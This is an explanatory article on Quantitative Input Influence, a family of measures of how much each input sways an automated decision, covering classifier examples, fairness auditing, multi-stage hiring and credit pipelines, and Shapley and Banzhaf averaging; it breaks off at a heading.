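# Quantitative Input Influence and Transparency in Multi-Stage Automated Decisions

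## Staged decisions and the question about influence

Quantitative Input Influence (QII) is a family of measures of how much each piece of information about a person sways an automated decision about that person. Datta, Sen and Zick introduced it in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016) for a single system that reads data and returns a decision. But many decisions take more than one step. A mortgage lender looks at a credit score that already reflects earlier lenders' decisions. An employer chooses whom to interview and then hires one of the interviewees. In *Fair Pipelines* (2017), Bower, Kitchen and colleagues called such a process a pipeline and asked how influence changes as a case moves through it.

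Real pipelines can be long. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, describe how one municipality fills its senior posts. A recruiter and a hiring manager each score every candidate's CV on a four-grade scale, then meet and agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test with an outside firm and have an interview about their competences. The recruiter checks references, and the hiring manager makes the final choice.

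A rejected candidate wants to know which step ruled them out and what would have changed the result. The HR manager, who has to audit the process for equal treatment, wants to know whether everyone faced the same criteria. If the candidate appeals, the person hearing the appeal has to work out whether the facts the candidate now raises would have changed the decision. A regulator's interest is wider, as in Datta and colleagues' example of software that predicts who will commit crimes and sends the police to visit them. Someone who gets a visit may ask whether race or a recent criminal record put them on the list, while an oversight agency will ask how much race influences the system's decisions across the whole population.

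All of these people have practical reasons to ask which inputs mattered. The answer can expose discrimination and help hold someone accountable for it. It can also reveal an error, such as a wrong entry in a credit file, or show a refused applicant what to improve before reapplying.

### Using an input and merely tracking it

A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that sorts new cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Its inputs, or features, are facts about each case, such as age, income and education. Datta and colleagues assume that whoever tests the classifier has black-box access, meaning they can set every input and see every output without having to look inside. The tester also needs the data on which the system operates.

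That assumption is reasonable for a company testing its own system, or for an auditor the company has given access. It is too strong for outside researchers studying, say, targeted advertising, because they control only some of the inputs and see only some of the outputs.

Datta and colleagues use the example of a moving company that hires with the help of a classifier to explain why they set inputs instead of just looking at who gets approved. The classifier reads each applicant's age, gender, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education. Men in the applicant pool can lift more on average than women, so gender and lifting ability are correlated with each other and with getting the job. An analyst who only compares columns of data therefore can't tell whether the company is picking men or picking strong people. The difference matters in US discrimination law, where a defence of business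 necessity could cover a system that relies on lifting ability.

The classifier approves 20% of the women. The analyst replaces the gender in every woman's record with a random value, leaves the rest of the record alone, and runs the classifier again. It approves the same number of women. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. The analyst concludes that, for this classifier, lifting ability has more influence than gender on whether women get approved.

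Datta and colleagues don't give the other figures, but the following ones fit if the 20% means percentage points. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, that the rule is to approve anyone who can lift 50 kilograms, and that 60 of the men and 20 of the women can. Approval is then closely related to gender, with 60% of the men approved and 20% of the women. Changing "woman" to "man" in a record doesn't affect the decision, because the rule doesn't use that field. But if each woman's lifting result is replaced with one drawn at random from all 200 applicants, 80 of whom pass, the women's approval rate rises from 20% to 40% on average.

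The gap between 60% and 20% is an association, meaning that two things vary together for whatever reason. Overwriting a field is an intervention. It sets one input without regard to the others, which breaks the correlation between them, so any change in the output must come from how the classifier uses that input.

Datta and colleagues also checked the contrast on real data. They trained classifiers to predict income from US census records and arrests from a long-running survey of young Americans, once with gender among the inputs and once without. For logistic regression, a simple and very common type of classifier, the correlation between gender and the income predictions was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. For a support vector machine, a more flexible type, the correlation between gender and the arrest predictions rose from 0.247 to 0.260 when they removed gender. Gender's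 QII fell to zero in both cases, from 0.036 for the income classifier and 0.149 for the arrest classifier.

The zeros are expected, since a classifier that never reads gender can't react to a change in it. The small change in the correlations is more informative, because it means that someone who had only the correlations couldn't have told which of the two classifiers was using gender.

A measure of influence therefore depends on the experiment used to obtain it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, credits QII with separating the question about influence from the technique for estimating the answer. According to the survey, an input's influence score is meaningful only after one specifies how the input is changed.

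### Straight pipelines and their variations

The discussion so far concerns a single system making a single decision, as does much of the later work on explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), for example, reconstructs a method for choosing the "principal reasons" that a lender gives to a refused applicant. The method groups related inputs into factors, so several measures of credit history might form one factor. It then divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares. The paper covers only refusals that result from the model and its threshold, and excludes human intervention.

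Bower and colleagues wanted to study the whole process. Their basic object is the straight pipeline, which has $T$ stages in a fixed order. At stage $t$ a decision function $f_t$ takes the case $x$, and possibly some of the decisions from earlier stages, and produces a decision, written $\hat f_t(x)$. After every stage but the last, a rule $g_t$ reads that decision and returns 1 if the case may go on, or 0 if it stops there. The outcome for $x$ is

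$$
P(x)=\begin{cases}\hat f_T(x) & \text{if } g_t(\hat f_t(x))=1 \text{ for every } t=1,\dots,T-1,\\[2pt] \text{FAIL} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The last stage decides the outcome, but only for cases that every earlier stage let through. Each stage can belong to a different organisation with its own goals, which is a large part of why Bower and colleagues find pipelines worth studying.

Hiring is their example of a filtering pipeline, in which each stage gives a yes or a no and only those who get a yes move on. The first stage decides who gets an interview and the next decides who gets the job, so the hiring rule is never applied to an applicant who doesn't get an interview.

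In a cumulative pipeline, later stages use earlier decisions as inputs. In the parole example, a court system computes a risk score for a defendant. If the defendant is convicted, a judge sets a sentence. Later, a parole board that can see both the score and the sentence decides on release. A fact about the defendant that raised the risk score can therefore reach the parole board by several routes.

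In an informed pipeline, a stage receives summary statistics about the outcomes of earlier stages. Hiring becomes informed if the people who make the final choice also learn the make-up of the applicant pool by race, gender and age. One applicant's outcome can then depend on who else applied. The formula above does not represent this dependence explicitly. Bower and colleagues include the statistics in $f_t$, and they acknowledge that their notation cannot express linked decisions that each react to statistics about the other.

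The looping pipeline appears only in their discussion of mortgages. A lender uses an applicant's FICO score, the standard American credit score, to decide on a mortgage. That score depends on earlier credit and loan decisions, in which lenders also used the score. Because the score comes both before and after the decision, the process isn't a straight pipeline unless one unrolls it over time.

These types overlap. The same hiring process can be both filtering and informed, and the parole example also involves some filtering, since only a convicted defendant gets a sentence. This makes it harder to say how anything "differs by type", because a difference between two real pipelines may come from any of several features they don't share.

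### The two questions from 2017

*Fair Pipelines* is mostly about fairness, and its questions about transparency take up a few lines in a closing list of future work. Bower and colleagues ask how transparent a pipeline can be. They suggest measuring transparency by "qualitative input influence" and asking whether that measure is cumulative, and whether the answer depends on the type of pipeline. They also ask whether one needs information at each stage or whether it is "sufficient to have good information of only the final decision." "Qualitative" is presumably a slip, since they cite the 2016 paper on quantitative input influence for it.

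Bower and colleagues don't answer either question, and they don't define "cumulative". Here, an input's stage influence means its influence on the output of one stage when the outputs of earlier stages are held at their original values. Its end-to-end influence means its influence on the final decision, including its effects through all the stages. Suppose that overwriting a test result changes the interview decision for 30% of applicants and, among those who reach the last stage, changes the hiring decision for 20%. On the most literal reading of "cumulative", the end-to-end influence should be 50%. On a weaker reading, there only has to be some fixed rule for getting the end-to-end figure from the stage figures. Bower and colleagues had just proved such a rule for fairness, where the stages multiply under certain assumptions, and perhaps this made them wonder about influence.

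The question about the final decision is also ambiguous, because "the final decision" could mean the rule at the last stage or the outcome of the whole pipeline. Suppose the moving company screens CVs with a rule that takes gender as an input, then picks from the remaining applicants by lifting ability alone. An auditor who tests only the last stage will find that gender has no influence. An auditor who can submit altered CVs at the start and see who gets hired may well find some influence, but won't learn from this which stage is responsible.

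No later paper seems to answer either question directly, though several come close. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) studied staged decisions, such as hiring a team and later promoting its best performer. They found that the unfairness of a pipeline can be arbitrary even with two stages, and that naive auditing fails to uncover systematic unfairness. These findings concern a pipeline's fairness, which is different from an input's influence.

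Other researchers have traced influence through chains of models without considering types of pipeline. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Chains*, separate a feature's direct influence on a prediction from its influence through earlier predictions in the chain. In their example, a model predicts obesity and then uses that prediction to predict psoriasis, so eating habits can affect the psoriasis prediction even when the psoriasis model gives them no direct weight. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes a related way to pass credit back from the last model to the original inputs. Both papers use measures other than QII.

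*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to evidence on accumulation. It reports an audit of a pipeline that screens Bitcoin transactions for illicit activity. An early stage computes a risk score, which affects whether the pipeline escalates a case to a suspicious activity report. The score has this effect through two paths, a fixed rule and a language model that acts as a judge. In one configuration, the direct effect of the score was 0.32 and the effect through the judge was zero, but a further 0.09 appeared only when both paths changed together, so the effects of the separate paths did not add up to the total. The zero follows from the pipeline's design, and the audit varied an intermediate score, whereas QII would vary an applicant's original data. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects influence to be additive in general.

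The study of municipal hiring by Brännström and colleagues is the nearest work on whether information about the final decision is enough. It cites neither *Fair Pipelines* nor the QII paper, and it does not measure influence. The researchers list the questions that people in different roles need answered and check whether the process could provide the answers. (One researcher co-owns the firm that carried out the underlying audit.) Even before any AI tool was introduced, the HR manager could not reconstruct from the records how the municipality had reached a given decision. The problem was in the middle of the pipeline, where recruiters and hiring managers agreed on the shortlist in an informal meeting and nobody formally recorded their reasons. After the assessment, the municipality adopted logging routines for such decisions.

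## Measuring the influence of one input

The moving-company test overwrites one field at random and compares the results before and after. Datta and colleagues generalise it by letting the analyst choose which result to compare. This is the quantity of interest, $Q$, and it can be any number that describes the system's decisions, such as the share of women it approves. The QII of input $i$ is the difference that the overwriting makes:

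$$\iota_Q(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

Here $X$ is the record of a person drawn at random from the population, so $Q(X)$ describes the actual decisions. $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same record with the value of input $i$ replaced by $U_i$, which the analyst copies from a second person drawn independently from the same population. $U_i$ therefore has the same distribution as input $i$ has in the population (its marginal distribution), but it is independent of the rest of the first person's record. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability of drawing record $x$, then the probability of drawing $x$ first and $u$ second is $\pi(x)\pi(u)$.

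This version is called unary QII because it changes one input at a time. Measuring the influence of inputs that matter only in combination requires extending QII to sets of inputs.

The analyst doesn't know $\pi$ and has to draw both people from a dataset. Datta and colleagues calculate that 37,000 samples are enough for an estimate to be within 0.01 of the correct value at least 95% of the time, however large the dataset is. With that many samples, computing average QII (defined below) on the census data took under a second for logistic regression and more than five minutes for a support vector machine, because the latter is slow to classify each case.

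### The same redraw, four quantities of interest

In the moving company example, 60 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women can lift the required weight. The classifier $c$ returns 1 (approve) for these 80 people and 0 for everyone else. A redrawn lifting result is a pass with probability 80/200 = 0.4.

For one applicant $x$, the quantity of interest can be the probability of approval:

$$\iota^{x}_{\text{ind}}(i)=P(c(X)=1\mid X=x)-P(c(X_{-i}U_i)=1\mid X=x).$$

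For a woman who can't lift the weight, this comes to $0-0.4=-0.4$. The minus sign means that her actual lifting result counts against her. If she only wants to know how much the result mattered, a better quantity of interest is the probability of the decision she actually got. That probability is 1 before the redraw, so the influence is simply the chance that the redraw changes her decision:

$$\iota^{x}_{\text{act}}(i)=1-P(c(X_{-i}U_i)=c(x)\mid X=x)=P(c(X_{-i}U_i)\neq c(x)\mid X=x).$$

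The probability that a redraw changes the decision is 0.4 for her and 0.6 for someone who passed. Average QII is the average of this probability over the whole population. For lifting ability, it is $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.4=0.48$.

To get the influence on a group $Y$, the analyst compares the group's approval rate before and after:

$$\iota^{Y}_{\text{grp}}(i)=P(c(X)=1\mid X\in Y)-P(c(X_{-i}U_i)=1\mid X\in Y).$$

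Lifting ability has an influence of $0.2-0.4=-0.2$ on women's approval rate and $0.6-0.4=+0.2$ on men's. Each group consists of its original members, even when the analyst redraws gender. The influence on the approval rate of all 200 applicants is zero, because the gains and losses cancel out. The same input can therefore have an influence of 0.48 or 0, depending on the quantity of interest.

Finally, there is group disparity, the gap between a group's approval rate and everyone else's:

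$$Q^{Y}_{\text{disp}}(\cdot)=\big|P(c(\cdot)=1\mid X\in Y)-P(c(\cdot)=1\mid X\notin Y)\big|.$$

American employment practice has a rule of thumb that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Datta and colleagues use the difference between the rates instead of their ratio because the ratio is unstable when few people get approved. In the example, redrawing lifting ability brings both rates to 40%, so its influence on the gap is $0.4-0=0.4$. One drawback they don't discuss is that, because they take the absolute value of the difference, a redraw that turned a ten-point gap in favour of men into a ten-point gap in favour of women would have zero influence.

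Gender scores zero on all of these measures.

### A pivotal input and a changed decision

Datta and colleagues describe average QII as the probability that an input is pivotal. This is slightly imprecise if "pivotal" means that changing the input alone can change the decision, because a random redraw often returns the original value.

A small example, not taken from the paper, shows the difference. The inputs are three fair coins, A, B and C, and the rule is to approve if A is heads and at least one of B and C is heads. There are eight equally likely records.

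| Input | Pivotal when | Share of records | Average QII |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C is heads | 6 of 8 | 3/8 |
| B | A is heads and C is tails | 2 of 8 | 1/8 |
| C | A is heads and B is tails | 2 of 8 | 1/8 |

A is pivotal in three quarters of cases, meaning that flipping it would change the decision. A is a fair coin, so redrawing it gives the same value half the time and changes the decision in only three eighths of cases. For a fair coin under any rule, average QII is half the probability of being pivotal, so it can't exceed 0.5.

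Rare values lower the figure much further. Suppose a rule refuses everyone with a criminal conviction and approves everyone else, and 2% of people have a conviction. The conviction field determines every decision, yet its average QII is only $2\times0.02\times0.98\approx0.04$, because a redraw almost always replaces "none" with "none". For a person with a conviction, the field's influence on their own decision is 0.98. An oversight agency that looked only at the average could easily miss this input, so a low average QII is weak evidence that a field is harmless.

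### Withholding gender from the classifier

Datta and colleagues trained four types of classifier with gender and then without it. They used logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, and a forest, which combines many such trees. Removing gender barely changed the correlations or the mutual information, which measures how much one learns about a person's gender from the decision.

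| Classifier and data | Mutual information, with gender | Without | QII of gender, with gender | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, income | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Decision tree, income | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Forest, income | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0 |
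| Support vector machine, arrests | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Decision tree, arrests | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Forest, arrests | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0 |

The researchers also compared men's and women's rates of positive classification. This measure of association did change a fair amount, falling from 0.335 to 0.228 for the decision tree on the arrests data. But it rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four, so it was no better a guide than the correlations.

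The QII figures in the table look small partly because redraws often leave gender unchanged. The census data has 21,790 men and 10,771 women, so a redraw changes a man's gender a third of the time and a woman's two thirds of the time. The logistic regression's QII of 0.036 therefore means that switching gender would change its prediction for between 5% and 11% of people, depending on how many of those affected are men.

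Datta and colleagues also tested QII on discrimination they had introduced themselves. They assigned people ZIP codes at random, marked a fraction of the codes as discriminatory, and automatically gave a negative decision to everyone in the protected group who lived in a marked ZIP code. As the fraction grew, gender's average QII in the income data rose almost linearly. This is expected, because gender decides the outcome for people in the marked areas whom the classifier would otherwise approve, and the number of such people grows with the number of marked codes. Marital status had been the most influential input, but its influence fell because it no longer made any difference for women in the marked areas.

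So QII detected a bias whose size the researchers controlled. It was an easy case, though, because random ZIP codes aren't correlated with anything else. In real redlining, where a lender or insurer avoids certain neighbourhoods, ZIP code is correlated with race and income.

### Influence on the gap between groups

Datta and colleagues use group disparity to look for proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected attribute. By their definition, an input that widens the gap between groups has a positive influence, because redrawing the input at random shrinks the gap. Their charts and discussion use the opposite sign, subtracting the gap before the redraw from the gap after it. The figures here follow the definition, so their signs are the reverse of those in the charts.

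In the income data, the classifier's use of marital status contributed more to the gap between men and women (an influence of 0.09) than its use of gender (0.07). Occupation, age, working hours and two measures of education each had an influence of about 0.02. "Relationship", which records a person's place in the household, had an influence of −0.09, so redrawing it widened the gap by as much as redrawing marital status narrowed it.

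In the arrests data, drug history had an influence of −0.08 on the gap between racial groups, smoking history had −0.05, and race had 0.01. Although drug history is correlated with race, the classifier's use of it made the gap smaller.

Datta and colleagues infer from the income results that a classifier that did not use most of these inputs would be fairer. The results don't support that inference if it means training a new classifier without them. Scrambling an input in a finished classifier leaves the rest of it unchanged, but a newly trained classifier can make up for a missing input by using others that are correlated with it. In their own experiment, the decisions stayed just as closely related to gender after they withheld it.

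### People who could not exist

The main objection to QII is about the redraw itself. It goes like this:

1. In real data, inputs depend on one another.
2. An independent redraw ignores this, so some of the altered records describe people who could not exist.
3. The classifier has learned nothing about such people, so its output for them is close to arbitrary.
4. QII averages over those outputs with all the others, so it can misstate how much an input matters for real people.

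Inputs are dependent, so redrawing one separately from the others can produce impossible people. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that testing how much pregnancy matters in a model that also includes gender would involve pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The finding about marital status may have the same problem. The relationship field includes "husband" and "wife", so redrawing it turns some women into husbands, and redrawing marital status produces wives who have never married. Datta and colleagues don't report how much of the 0.09 comes from records like these.

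Experiments support the claim that classifiers behave arbitrarily on such records. Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model's predictions get when an analyst shuffles one column of the data. Datta and colleagues noted in 2016 that this shuffling is an independent redraw. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that for a perfect predictor, under squared error, permutation importance equals the average squared change in the prediction. When predictions are 0 or 1, the squared change is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is average QII.

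Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula, a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had the same weight, so they should have come out as equally important, and they did when all the inputs were independent. But when the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, they ranked above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above an input with a larger weight. The order was still correct in linear models.

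A simpler simulation showed why. The forest received two strongly correlated inputs, but the outcome depended on only one. The forest's predictions depended mostly on the relevant input, except in regions without data, where they varied with both. Shuffling moved many test points into such regions.

Another criticism is that this method ignores causal links between inputs. Education affects people's occupations, so an analyst who redraws education but leaves occupation unchanged misses the effect education has on predicted income through occupation. Such indirect effects can matter a lot for protected attributes. *Disentangling Influence* (2019) reports that sex had substantially more influence on a classifier trained on the same census data when indirect effects were counted.

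### The reply: a program's inputs are only fields

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent redraws by distinguishing a person's actual feature, such as being pregnant, from the input given to the program, which usually has the same value. Pregnancy depends on sex in the world, but the program takes them as two separate fields, and a tester can set each to any value. The only causal fact the tester needs is that the inputs cause the output.

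Suppose that the tester sets the inputs in some group $T$ to the values $x_T$ and leaves the others to vary as they naturally do. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone has set, the expected output is

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb E[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})],$$

where $f$ is the program and $X_{\bar T}$ are the remaining inputs, drawn without regard to $x_T$. For an individual's outcome, unary QII is the special case in which $T$ contains every input except $i$. Janzing and colleagues say themselves that the 2016 paper already had all of these ideas, at least implicitly.

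They were arguing against a different proposal, the conditional approach, in which the analyst draws the remaining inputs only from people who share the values $x_T$. This approach never produces combinations of inputs that no real person has. Their counterexample has two yes/no inputs that always agree and a program that returns the first and never reads the second. For a person whose inputs are both 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. They divide this difference between the inputs with the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which one can add the inputs. The conditional approach gives each input 0.25, because the second input reveals the first. With independent redraws, the second input gets no credit.

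They also ran experiments with linear functions, where independent redraws gave much smaller errors. I wouldn't give this result much weight, since they took the right answer from the function's coefficients, and independent redraws give that answer by construction when the function is linear.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the same side and objects that the conditional approach treats every correlation as causal. Rozenfeld accepts that independent redraws produce impossible cases, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation that analysts can often at least partly fix.

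The reply to the complaint about causes holds for what the program does with its fields, but it doesn't extend to what would happen in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings. They prove that, under strict conditions, an input with a non-zero average effect on the prediction is a direct cause of the real outcome. Among other things, the data must include every relevant variable, the model must match the true probabilities exactly, and no input may be an effect of the outcome.

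The reply is less convincing about impossible people. What the program returns for a pregnant man is a fact about the program, but it is not a fact about how the program treats anyone. Take the two inputs that always agree, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and compare three programs:

| Program | Average QII of first input | Average QII of second input |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first input | 0.5 | 0 |
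| Return the second input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Return 1 only if both are 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three programs make the same decision for every person who exists, but QII distinguishes between them. If the first input is gender and the second is a lawful criterion, a court may well care which program the company runs. The distinction is much less useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would have to change.

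### Rejoinders from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers hold that an explanation should use only combinations of inputs that are consistent with the data. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which deals with systems that learn by trial and error, argues that if a redraw produces an invalid state, the change in the system's behaviour has no interpretation. It also plays down the advantage of giving zero to unused inputs, because trained models tend to use every input at least a little. That is fair for most inputs, but an auditor checking that a company has removed gender from its classifier needs a measure that gives zero to unused inputs.

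*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues more narrowly that the conditional approach is the relevant one when the question is which inputs carry information about the prediction in the population as it is. For that question, the impossible cases are a real drawback of the other approach. This is compatible with the position of Janzing and colleagues, who were asking about the effect of changing an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

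Borgonovo and colleagues still redraw the input's values, but restrict how. In one of their methods, the analyst converts each input to a scale on which it follows a bell curve, predicts the input being measured from all the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors between people. The analyst then adds the shuffled errors to the predictions and reverses the conversion to get the new values. If the dependence between the inputs has a standard form called a Gaussian copula, the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones.

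However, this method measures only what an input adds to the others. If two inputs always agree, there are no prediction errors to shuffle, so every redraw returns the old value and both inputs get an influence of zero, even in a program that only returns the first. A company could use gender openly and score close to zero if its other data predicted gender well enough. For detecting discrimination, this seems worse than occasionally testing an impossible combination of inputs, such as a pregnant man.

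The general scheme of the 2016 paper does not cover restricted redraws either, because in its formula the replacement value never depends on the record it goes into. Datta and colleagues do allow replacement values from other distributions, for instance from one fixed reference person.

Other researchers want to count the effects that one input has through another. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. The first lies between 0 and 1, the second equals the first plus a separate amount between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of the two inputs. When the first input is 1 and the second is 2, redrawing the first independently can't change the output, because the new value is never above 1. The first input's QII is therefore zero, even though half of the second input's value came from the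 first. The paper's method follows the causal links between inputs and attributes 1.5 of the output of 2 to the first input.

The conditional approach stays within the data, but it doesn't account for which inputs cause which. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) considers a model that relies equally on two inputs, one of which fully causes the other, and notes that the conditional approach gives them equal credit. To correct this, the analyst needs to know the causal links, which are often uncertain. *Causal SHAP* (2025) describes a way to estimate them from the data, but any mistake in the estimated links carries over into the influence scores.

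Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, accept that several notions of influence can be valid at once. In their example, a delay to train A holds up train B, which then holds up train C. One can ask how late C would have been if B had been on time, or if B had added no delay to what it inherited from A. To answer the second question, they redraw only the part of an input that its causes don't explain. This keeps the data realistic and preserves the causal structure, but it requires a full causal model, whereas QII needs only black-box access and a dataset.

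The choice may not matter much to the people who read the explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value, and collected 3,735 case reviews. Participants found the version that redraws each missing input independently the clearest, with odds of a "clear" rating about 1.5 times the average. The conditional version made them more confident in their decisions than having no explanation, but no version made their decisions more accurate.

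Causal links between inputs are harder to ignore in a pipeline, because one input causes another by design. A lender's model may read both an applicant's income and a risk score that an earlier stage computed from that income. An auditor can measure income's stage influence by redrawing income and keeping the old score, or its end-to-end influence by redrawing income and letting the earlier stage compute a new score. The causal link is a program, so an auditor with access to both stages can run it instead of guessing at a causal graph.

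## Measuring the influence of inputs that act together

Redrawing one input at a time misses the influence of inputs that only matter in combination. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that approves only people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, redrawing age alone can't change the decision because their income is still low, and redrawing income alone can't change it because they are still young. Both inputs therefore have a QII of zero for this person, even though they are the classifier's only inputs.

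For more than half of the 19,537 people evaluated in the census data, no single input had any influence on their outcome. A report based on unary QII would therefore give each of them a score of zero for every input.

### Redrawing several inputs at once

Set QII treats a group of inputs as if they were one. For a set $S$ of inputs,

$$\iota_Q(S)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-S}U_S).$$

The analyst copies all the replacement values $U_S$ from the same second person, so the inputs in $S$ stay correlated with each other but not with the rest of the record. Suppose half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are independent. When both inputs are redrawn, the young person with a low income is approved a quarter of the time. If the quantity of interest is the probability of that person's original decision, the set QII of age and income is 1/4.

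Marginal QII is what one input adds to a set:

$$\iota_Q(i,S)=\iota_Q(S\cup\{i\})-\iota_Q(S).$$

Redrawing income adds nothing by itself in this example, but it adds 1/4 once the analyst has redrawn age. An input has a marginal QII for every set of other inputs. With the 13 inputs in the census data, each input has 4,096 marginal QIIs, so the analyst needs a way to average them.

Datta and colleagues take the averages from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the value $v(S)$ that each group $S$ can achieve together. In a parliament, for example, $v(S)$ is 1 if the parties in $S$ have enough seats to pass a bill and 0 if they don't. Theorists use this game to measure each party's power. For QII, the players are the inputs and $v(S)$ is the set QII of $S$.

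### The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index

Let $m_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ be what input $i$ adds to the set $S$. The Shapley value averages this over all $n!$ orders in which one can replace the inputs, where $P_i(\sigma)$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in the order $\sigma$. The Banzhaf index averages it over all sets of other inputs:

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} m_i(P_i(\sigma)),\qquad \beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} m_i(S).$$

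With only two inputs the formulas agree, and age and income get 1/8 each. The three-coin example from the previous section shows how they differ with more inputs. The rule was to approve if A is heads and at least one of B and C is heads. If a record has three tails, redrawing only one coin cannot change the decision. Redrawing A and B, or A and C, changes it with probability 2/8. Redrawing B and C never changes it, and redrawing all three changes it with probability 3/8.

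| Order of replacement | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| B, A, C | 2/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| B, C, A | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

The Shapley values sum to 9/24, or 3/8, which is the influence of all three coins together. A adds 0 to the empty set, 2/8 to B, 2/8 to C and 3/8 to the pair, so its Banzhaf index is 7/32. B and C get 3/32 each. The three indices sum to 13/32, slightly more than the total influence of 12/32.

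The Shapley value gives equal weight to each set size, while the Banzhaf index gives almost all its weight to sets of about half the inputs (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026, *Feature Attribution*). In the census data, the effect of redrawing an input alone has a weight of 1/13 in its Shapley value but only 1/4,096 in its Banzhaf index.

Datta and colleagues think the Banzhaf index is more appropriate when influence comes from large sets of inputs, and the Shapley value when small sets may matter too. They choose the Shapley value but regard the choice as normative. Neither index accounts for which changes are possible or desirable, so an analyst who can only change a few inputs at once might prefer to average over small sets. The indices also behave differently when one decision is nested inside another, as in a pipeline.

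### The axioms

Game theorists usually defend such a formula by listing properties it should have and proving that no other formula has them all. Five properties matter here:

- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Efficiency: the values of all the inputs sum to $v(N)$, the influence of replacing the whole record.
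- Additivity: if $v(S)=v_1(S)+v_2(S)$ for every set, then each input's value in the game $v$ is the sum of its values in $v_1$ and $v_2$.
- Monotonicity: if an input adds at least as much to every set in one game as it does in another, its value in the first game is at least as high.

The Shapley value has all five properties. The table shows efficiency, because each row ends with the whole record replaced and so must sum to 3/8. The Banzhaf index lacks efficiency but has a property that the Shapley value lacks. If two inputs are merged, the Banzhaf index of the merged input is the sum of the two old ones. Merging B and C gives an index of 6/32, as expected, whereas their combined Shapley value rises from 0.167 to 0.188. This difference matters in practice because the census data records education twice, once as a level and once as a number. A company could shift its Shapley values somewhat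 by splitting or merging fields.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one with symmetry, dummy, efficiency and additivity. Datta and colleagues don't rely on this theorem, because they think additivity "makes little intuitive sense" for influence. They say it would imply that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant. They rely instead on H. P. Young's 1985 theorem that the Shapley value is the only formula with symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity. They defend monotonicity with the example of someone who receives reports on two loan applications. They argue that if gender consistently had a larger effect on one of the decisions, it should have a higher score in the report on that decision.

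However, the Shapley value is additive whether or not one assumes it, because it is an average of differences between values of $v$. Adding two games therefore adds their Shapley values. The objection is also strange for QII, since doubling $Q$ doubles $Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i)$ by definition, and nobody minds that an influence of 0.2 becomes 20 when approval rates are measured in percentage points. Acharya and de Raaij put the problem better when they call additivity "a bit harder to argue for" than symmetry or dummy, since a reasonable formula might not have it. Young's theorem is a better defence of the Shapley value because it doesn't require additivity as a premise.

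### The measure from 2015

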